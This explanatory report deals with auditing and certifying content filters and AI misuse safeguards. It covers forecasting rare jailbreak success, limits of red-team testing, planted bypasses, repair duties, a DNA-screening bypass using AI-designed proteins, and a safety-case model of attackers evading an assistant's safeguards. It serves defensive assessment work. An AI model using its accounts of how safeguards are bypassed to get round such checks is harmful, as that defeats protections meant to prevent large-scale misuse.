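From the top row to the next, −ln *p* falls to 75% of its value, and the forecast assumes that it keeps doing so. Among 100,000 requests, then, the worst should succeed about once in 50 tries, though nothing in the test came close to that. (The real method fits a line through the ten highest values instead of using two.)

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had an AI model write 100,000 requests for each substance, used 100 to 1,000 of them as the test, and forecast the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 requests based on a test of 900 were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all test sizes.

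The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low is falsely reassuring. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard distribution to all the values.

If a forecast of 2% is accurate to within a factor of ten, the true chance could be anywhere from 0.2% to 20%. That is still useful to an auditor who wants to know whether a risk is closer to one in a million or one in a hundred. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of many requests succeeds, which can be high even when each request is unlikely to succeed.

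Most of the experiments measured how likely the model was to produce one particular harmful sentence, because that is quick to compute. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers and searched them for a telltale word, which is closer to real misuse. The forecasts were still reasonably accurate. The study's larger sets were at most a thousand times the size of the tests, but a popular service may handle billions of requests.

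For a certificate, the most important limit is that the test requests and the later ones came from the same source. The simulated attackers never adjusted a request after a refusal. Jones and colleagues say that real adversaries may adapt and that their study didn't cover adaptation. Their forecast therefore applies to many people trying the same sort of thing, and one person who invents a new approach could make it wrong.

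Newer work estimates rare failures more directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts a technique from statistical physics called adaptive multilevel splitting. In this technique, the tester keeps the attempts that came closest to failure, generates variations on them, and repeats the process with the closest of those. If one attempt in ten reaches each new level of closeness and there are six levels, the last being failure, the probability of failure is one in a million, and the tester needs far fewer than a million attempts to estimate it. The paper describes the approach as complementary to forecasting, since its estimates could serve as the forecast's starting values.

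These ideas would need some adaptation for a printer filter. A classifier normally gives the same file the same score every time, so its elicitation probability for any file is either 0 or 1. An auditor could instead measure how far below the threshold the lowest-scoring gun files fall as the sample grows, though a file just above the threshold would count as a near miss. The auditor would first have to establish whether those scores follow a regular enough pattern to forecast from.

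### How far does a clean record reach?

Aviation engineers met the limits of testing decades ago. Rules for civil aircraft called for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how anyone could show that software met such a figure. Suppose a program has run for *t₀* hours without failing, its failure rate is constant, and the assessor had no idea of the rate beforehand. The chance that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is:

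*t₀* ÷ (*t₀* + *t*)

When *t* equals *t₀*, this probability is one half, so the assessor has even odds of seeing about as many further hours without a failure as the test has already run. Even odds of a billion such hours would therefore require a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years on one machine.

Take the 480 hours from the printer test and assume, generously, that later attackers are no better than the red teams:

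| Further hours of attack | Chance that nobody finds a bypass |
| --- | --- |
| 480 | 50% |
| 4,800 | 9% |
| 48,000 | 1% |

If 1,000 hobbyists each spend a long weekend on the printer, they will reach the bottom row of the table. Anthropic's trials loosely fit the formula, which gives a filter that survived the bounty's 3,000 hours a 45% chance of surviving the public demonstration's 3,700 hours. One person did find a universal jailbreak during the demonstration, although the filter had changed since the bounty.

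An assessor who starts with good reasons for confidence can claim more than the tests alone would support, but the claim then depends mostly on those reasons. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to claim a million essentially has to believe in the million before the test begins. A maker's good record helps only a little. If all four of its earlier filters met the standard, and the assessor knows nothing else, the chance that the fifth does is (4 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2), or 83%.

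Repairing each weakness and testing again also gives diminishing returns, because testers tend to find the common faults first. Littlewood and Strigini report data from a military-style command and control system whose engineers repaired faults as failures revealed them. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and a clean record from before the repair is no evidence that it didn't.

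They were writing about software that fails by accident. Attackers search for failures deliberately, so a filter that needs a comparably low failure rate is in a worse position. Many filters don't need one. A regulator might reasonably accept a printer filter that somebody defeats every few months, provided the maker repairs it quickly. But if a filter guards against help with a biological weapon, one success could be a disaster. Testing can show far less about such a filter than the public would want, and making red-team exercises longer, within practical limits, won't close that gap.

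### Can the auditor test the testers?

An auditor can test how well a red team searches by planting bypasses for it to find. The auditor makes a private copy of the filter and puts back, say, ten weaknesses that the maker has already repaired. The red team then attacks the copy without knowing how many weaknesses the auditor put back or what they are.

Suppose the team finds seven of the ten and nothing else. Before the test, the auditor put the chance that the filter had one genuine bypass of similar difficulty at 50%. A team that finds 70% of such bypasses would miss it 30% of the time, so the chance falls to 23%. If the team had found two of the ten, the chance would fall only to 44%. Finding no genuine bypass is therefore stronger evidence when the team finds more of the ten.

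Ten planted bypasses give only a rough measurement of a team's detection power. If the team finds seven, its true power could be anywhere from 35% to 93%, and even finding all ten shows only that its power is at least 74%. Bias is a larger problem. The auditor can plant only bypasses that somebody has already found, and these are probably easier to find than the ones nobody has found, so the measured power is likely to be too high. The auditor can reduce this bias by planting bypasses that took earlier teams a long time to discover, and should report the results for those separately.

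Using varied teams reduces the chance that shared habits lead them all to miss the same bypass, but they can still all miss one that is hard for every team to find. If three teams each miss half of all bypasses, and their misses are independent, all three will miss a given bypass 12.5% of the time. Suppose instead that half the bypasses are easy and each team misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each team misses 90%. Each team still misses half overall, but even if their misses are independent within each group, all three will miss the same bypass 36.5% of the time.

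Littlewood and Strigini describe this effect in programs that separate groups wrote to the same specification. Combining the programs made failures rarer, but by much less than if they had failed independently, partly because the same inputs were difficult for everyone. For a printer filter, an auditor would want teams who find different things difficult, such as a gunsmith, a 3D animator and a machine-learning researcher, rather than three firms that hire from the same university course.

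The auditor can also withhold some types of attack from the developer. The developer might receive examples of eight of the ten known types to train on, and the auditor would test the filter on all ten. If it stops 98% of attempts of the eight familiar types but only 70% of the other two, the 70% is the better guide to how well it will stop new types. With more time, the developer could retrain the filter ten times, leaving out a different type each time, so that every type is tested once on a filter that wasn't trained on it.

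Suppose the filter does well against all ten types that the auditor held back. By the formula that Littlewood and Strigini use for a maker's record, the chance that it does well against an eleventh type is 11 ÷ 12, or 92%. That is optimistic, because the formula treats next year's invention as one more draw from the same collection as the first ten. The developer has also probably read about some of those ten.

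## What must happen after a certificate is issued?

The hypothetical printer filter from the section on attackers' effort earned its certificate in spring 2027. By autumn, designers had released gun designs that were not in any test collection, somebody had posted a bypass on a forum, and the maker had sent out a dozen updates. The certificate was still an accurate record of the spring test, but the printers were now running software the auditor had never seen.

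A ban on updates would keep the product identical to the one tested, but it would also keep every known weakness open.

### Patched or validated?

The United States has faced this choice for about thirty years with cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. Federal agencies that encrypt sensitive information must use a module validated under FIPS 140, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Private laboratories test the modules, and a joint US and Canadian programme issues the certificates. Each certificate covers only the exact versions the laboratory tested, and NIST treats encryption by an unvalidated module as no protection.

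In 2007, developers disclosed that a validated module from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, generated random numbers that were more predictable than they should have been, which can make secret keys easier to guess. If an agency had repaired the code itself, its encryption would have been better but would officially have counted as no encryption, so the agency could have kept its official status only by using the flawed module until a new version was validated.

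The US government has softened the rule. Makers can use a quicker route when a change only repairs a known vulnerability. A 2025 policy from FedRAMP, the programme that clears cloud services for federal use, also lets providers run patched versions of validated modules in some circumstances.

The problem is worse for content filters because they change more often. The consultants who studied the UK scheme expected each accreditation to take four to nine months. If a developer updates its filter weekly, the accredited version will be 17 to 39 updates behind when the accreditation arrives. Filters are also harder to retest. A laboratory can quickly check a repaired encryption routine because each input has one correct output, but retraining a classifier can change its score for every file.

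A regulator can avoid much of this problem by certifying a range of permitted changes together with the product. The maker of a printer filter could add files to its list of known guns at any time. It could release a retrained classifier after running agreed tests, which the assessor would spot-check. A new threshold or design would need a fresh assessment. In an emergency, the maker could release a repair first and test it fully within, say, 30 days. The US Food and Drug Administration already lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices get a plan for changes approved in advance.

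### Duties an assessor can check

Nobody can certify that a filter will never have a bypass, but an assessor can certify how quickly its maker closes one. Suppose a new bypass appears on average 60 days after the last repair. The share of the time that the filter is open to a known bypass is:

repair time ÷ (60 + repair time)

The filter can be bypassed a third of the time if repairs take 30 days, but only about 10% of the time if they take 7. To match that 10% with 30-day repairs, the maker would need a filter strong enough that new bypasses appeared only every 270 days. Faster repairs may well be cheaper than building such a filter.

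The repair time in the formula should run from when the bypass first circulated, as far as the assessor can establish, because offenders may share it for weeks before anybody reports it. Owners also have to install the repair. If 40% of them never install updates, their printers will remain permanently vulnerable to the first bypass.

A certificate for the printer filter could include duties like these (the figures are invented):

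| Duty | Requirement | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take in reports | A public address for reporting bypasses, with a reply in two working days | The assessor sends in test reports without identifying itself |
| Repair | One day for a single file, seven days for a reusable bypass | The assessor compares dates of reports and releases |
| Test for regressions | Every update faces all past bypasses and a fixed set of harmless jobs | The assessor reruns the tests on a sample of updates |
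| Monitor | A weekly search of sites that host gun files, and a review of near misses | The assessor reads the records and runs its own search |
| Notify | The regulator hears of any reusable bypass within 72 hours | The regulator compares notices with public posts |
| Expire | The certificate lapses after 12 months | The public register shows the date |
| Suspend | Sales stop if a repair is more than 30 days late | The regulator decides and publishes its reasons |
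| Retest | A full attack test each year and after any change of design | A fresh team attacks fresh files |

Regression tests catch old weaknesses that come back. If an old classifier flags 950 of 1,000 gun files and a retrained one flags 960, the new version may catch 30 files that the old one missed but miss 20 that the old one caught. The overall rate went up, but anyone who kept one of those 20 files can now print it.

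Monitoring is hard because random checks find few of the items a filter misses. In the first section's example, a filter with 95% detection missed 5 prohibited items in a million. A moderator who checked 10,000 unflagged items at random would have about a one-in-twenty chance of finding any of them. Reviewing items that scored just below the threshold will usually find more, although a good evasion may score far below it. Reports from outside are therefore likely to matter more than sampling.

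Collecting users' files for review also puts their privacy at risk. Technology and civil rights groups that opposed California's bill warned, in a letter quoted by the California Senate Committee on Public Safety, that a maker could become able to inspect everything its customers print, from medical devices to protest equipment. A maker could meet most of the monitoring duty by watching public file-sharing sites, without looking at anyone's print jobs.

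Suspension can recreate the FIPS dilemma. If a British platform is using an accredited detector under an Ofcom notice and the accreditation lapses, switching the detector off would let through everything it still catches. A suspension should normally stop new sales or new orders and leave the existing filter running until a better one replaces it.

### How California and the UK wrote the duty to update

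California's June text required standards under which a classifier would "have the capacity to implement regular updates" to the set of gun files it could detect. The update frequency had to reasonably account for how fast new designs appear, how mature the technology was, and what was feasible in operation. Read literally, this is a requirement about what the software can do, so a maker whose classifier could accept weekly updates might have met it without releasing any.

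Other versions of the bill were stricter. One had the Department of Justice set the frequency of updates and periodically review new detection techniques, according to an Assembly analysis. When the bill still included state certification, it required the state to revoke a classifier's certificate if the classifier missed required updates to its list, according to another Assembly analysis. Removing certification from the bill also removed this penalty. The department can still include an update requirement in its minimum standards if the enacted law ever takes effect.

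In the UK, the maintainability principle in Ofcom's May draft requires the developer to have procedures for maintaining performance after updates, monitor the product periodically, keep records of how it built the product and take in customers' feedback. The robustness principle also requires the developer to report any decline in performance over time and have ways of handling failures.

The UK draft is broader than the Californian text because it covers regressions and record-keeping as well as new content. It contains no repair deadline, expiry date or rule on suspension, but Ofcom could add these through its questions or its accreditation process. Neither text required a count of the days between a bypass appearing and being repaired, which is the figure that would matter most to users.

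### A bypass in DNA screening, and its repair

Biotechnology has a well-documented example of a coordinated repair. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen each request for sequences linked to toxins and disease-causing organisms. The tools do well on ordinary material. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* describes a blinded test in which every participating tool had a detection rate (sensitivity) above 95%.

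In 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wondered whether AI protein-design tools could produce altered toxins that screening software would miss. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that the tools could. Wittmann and co-authors published the full study in *Science* in October 2025. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that the study covered altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, mostly toxins and a few from viruses, and that the team sent the sequences to four developers of screening software.

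The experiment took place entirely on computers. The researchers used software to estimate which altered proteins would still work, and some probably wouldn't.

The tools initially missed hundreds of potentially dangerous sequences. One flagged only about 23% of the altered toxins, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. Most of the developers then upgraded their software. eWeek reports average detection of 72% after the upgrades, with nearly all of the most hazardous designs caught, while AIChE says only a few per cent still got through.

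The 72% figure probably covers all the altered sequences, and the higher rate only those most likely to work. Anyone writing a standard for these tools would have to choose between them. The higher rate is arguably the right one, because an altered toxin that does nothing is a failed evasion, but that rate relies on a computer's prediction of which proteins work.

The upgrades left other gaps. Some DNA suppliers don't screen orders at all, so better screening tools can't help there. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed out that today's software looks for known proteins of concern, and that predicting dangerous proteins nobody has made yet is harder.

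A later study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, gave four patched tools a harder test. Two performed well without changes and had capabilities beyond what the US framework for DNA synthesis requires. The other two improved after further upgrades. If all four had been certified on the basis of the first patch, their certificates would not have shown this difference.

The team kept its work confidential for ten months while it developed a patch and distributed it to DNA companies around the world, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. It borrowed its procedure from computer emergency response teams, which warn affected companies first and publish after those companies have had time to make repairs. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the researchers decided to tell anyone with the skill and tools to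 repeat the experiment within a few hours, reasoning that such people were already close enough to the problem to be included. They arranged for a separate biosecurity organisation to decide who gets access to the most sensitive data.

Ten months was a reasonable repair time here because, as far as anyone knew, only the researchers and the people they had told were aware of the weakness. It also helped that there were few developers and that they were willing to cooperate. Ten months would be much too long if criminals were already using the bypass. Somebody who alters a gun file is more likely to post it straight away, and hundreds of printer models may need the repair.

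The study recommended continuously testing the tools against new altered proteins and sharing more information, according to IDT, one of the participating DNA companies. All this was voluntary, but a certificate could make it mandatory, with a named contact at each company and an agreed period of secrecy before publication.

### From hours of effort to an estimate of risk

A regulator also needs to know whether bypasses take enough effort, and are fixed quickly enough, for the danger in question. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer might answer this for an AI assistant that could help people cause large-scale harm. Its hypothetical attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on the attack.

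The developer first has a red team try to get useful answers to a set of harmful requests. Each tester's results form a curve showing how many requests they had fulfilled after a given number of hours.

Real bans would keep interrupting the testers, so the system instead tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If a tester needs five working hours and would have lost four accounts, and each replacement takes three days, the effort is five hours plus twelve days. Most of that delay comes from the identity checks, which an ordinary classifier test would not measure.

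How quickly the developer fixes jailbreaks also matters. If an attacker needs the assistant's help for 100 days, a jailbreak that takes seven hours to find and then keeps working adds about one day to the attacker's work. If the developer closes each jailbreak within a day, as in the example safety case, the attacker may have to spend another seven hours for every day of help.

Next, the developer calculates the expected harm per year:

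*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers. The developer calculates the harm with no assistant, with an unprotected assistant and with a protected one. The harm that the protected assistant adds is the third result minus the first.

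The red team's measurements supply the curve for the protected assistant:

*p*protected(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*unprotected(*r*/*Q*)

An attacker with an unprotected assistant makes *Q* requests a day, so *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards, the same requests take *E*(*r*) days longer but give the attacker the same chance of success.

In a hypothetical example, someone must spend two extra days evading safeguards for each day's worth of requests. In 300 days, they get only as far as they would in 100 days without safeguards.

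| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | Success with no assistant | Success with unprotected assistant | Success with protected assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days | 50% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 90 days | 40% | 0.05% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 300 days | 10% | 1% | 5% | 1.2% |
| Average | | 0.12% | 0.95% | 0.16% |

With 100 attempts a year and $1 billion of damage from each success, the unprotected assistant adds $830 million of expected damage a year, and the protected one adds $40 million. The developer can release the protected assistant if $40 million a year is below its chosen limit.

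Finally, the developer asks what would happen if a universal jailbreak appeared tomorrow and removed all the protection. Clymer and colleagues simulated this using example figures. Because attacks take months, the risk took three months to rise above the limit, so a developer that repaired the safeguards or restricted access within one month would have acted in time. They call the one-month figure arbitrary. A month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave that case unsolved.

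Red teams can't measure the least reliable inputs, so experts have to estimate how many people will try (*a*), how long they will persist, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they would do (*D*). If *a* could plausibly be anything from 10 to 1,000, the final figure could vary a hundredfold. The proportional reduction in risk varies less, because *a* and *D* cancel out. In the example, the safeguards remove about 95% of the added risk however many people try.

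Even that depends on small differences between uncertain numbers. If the 1.2% in the table were really 1.5%, the damage added by the protected assistant would rise from $40 million to $70 million.

Some of the simplifying assumptions are also doubtful. In the simulation, a new jailbreak doesn't change how many people try, although a famous one could well attract more. The argument covers only novices following one route to harm, so an assessor would have to judge separately whether experts or other routes pose a larger risk. Clymer and colleagues accept that this is a toy model with some false assumptions. They propose choosing pessimistic values to compensate, but add that too much pessimism would raise false alarms and burden companies for no benefit.

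Safety cases have critics in older industries as well. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is. In 2006, a British aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that its safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An assessor can reduce this risk by paying a second group to argue that the safeguards will fail.

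### Who has a reason to find the next bypass?

All these duties depend on people reporting bad news, which may lose a maker money. Suppose a regulator fines makers $100,000 for each bypass, and a maker privately finds one that outsiders have a 30% chance of discovering. Reporting it costs the maker $100,000, while hiding it costs $30,000 on average. The regulator would do better to charge nothing for a bypass that the maker reports and repairs on time, and a lot for one that it hides. In this example, the penalty for hiding a bypass must be more than three times the cost of reporting and repairing it for the maker to save money by reporting.

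Self-attestation makes the problem worse if the law punishes only deliberate lies, because the maker then has a reason not to look for bypasses. The June text of California's bill went a little further, letting the attorney general investigate if the attestation form was incomplete or suggested that the printer might lack an effective filter. But the bill, as the Public Safety Committee summarised it, did not clearly cover a maker that filed an honest form, learned of a bypass a month later and did nothing.

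An outside assessor helps less if the maker chooses and pays that assessor, as makers do under FIPS 140. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) compared factories that hired their own auditors with factories whose auditors were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to repeat checks. Auditors hired by the factories often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The reformed system produced far fewer false passes, and the factories under it polluted less. The experiment tested the reforms together, so it can't show which mattered most, but a regulator of filters could copy all of them.

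Red teams face similar pressures. Clymer and colleagues warn that testers with shares in the developer gain from a smooth launch, and that testers who search for months get bored. They suggest hiring contractors without shares and replacing those who do much worse than their peers. They would also forbid the developer to train its safeguards on the testers' attempts, except through the same repair process that real users face. Otherwise the filter could become good at stopping only those testers.

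Secret test sets prevent that kind of tailoring, but they also protect the assessor's mistakes from criticism. In NIST's DNA-screening test, disagreements over particular sequences came partly from different definitions of a dangerous sequence. A maker that fails because of such a difference can't contest the result without seeing the items. One remedy is to replace a third of the test set each year and release the retired items, with harmless ones going to the public and the rest to approved reviewers. Makers could then appeal, and critics could check old results, while most of the current test stayed secret.

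A certificate could affect the maker's liability when somebody bypasses the filter to print a gun. Complete protection would leave the maker little reason to spend money on the filter after certification, while no protection would give it less in return for paying for a demanding test. A sensible compromise would protect the maker against claims over unreported bypasses if it had kept up the required monitoring, but withdraw that protection once a repair deadline had passed. This would give the maker a financial reason to finish repairs promptly.
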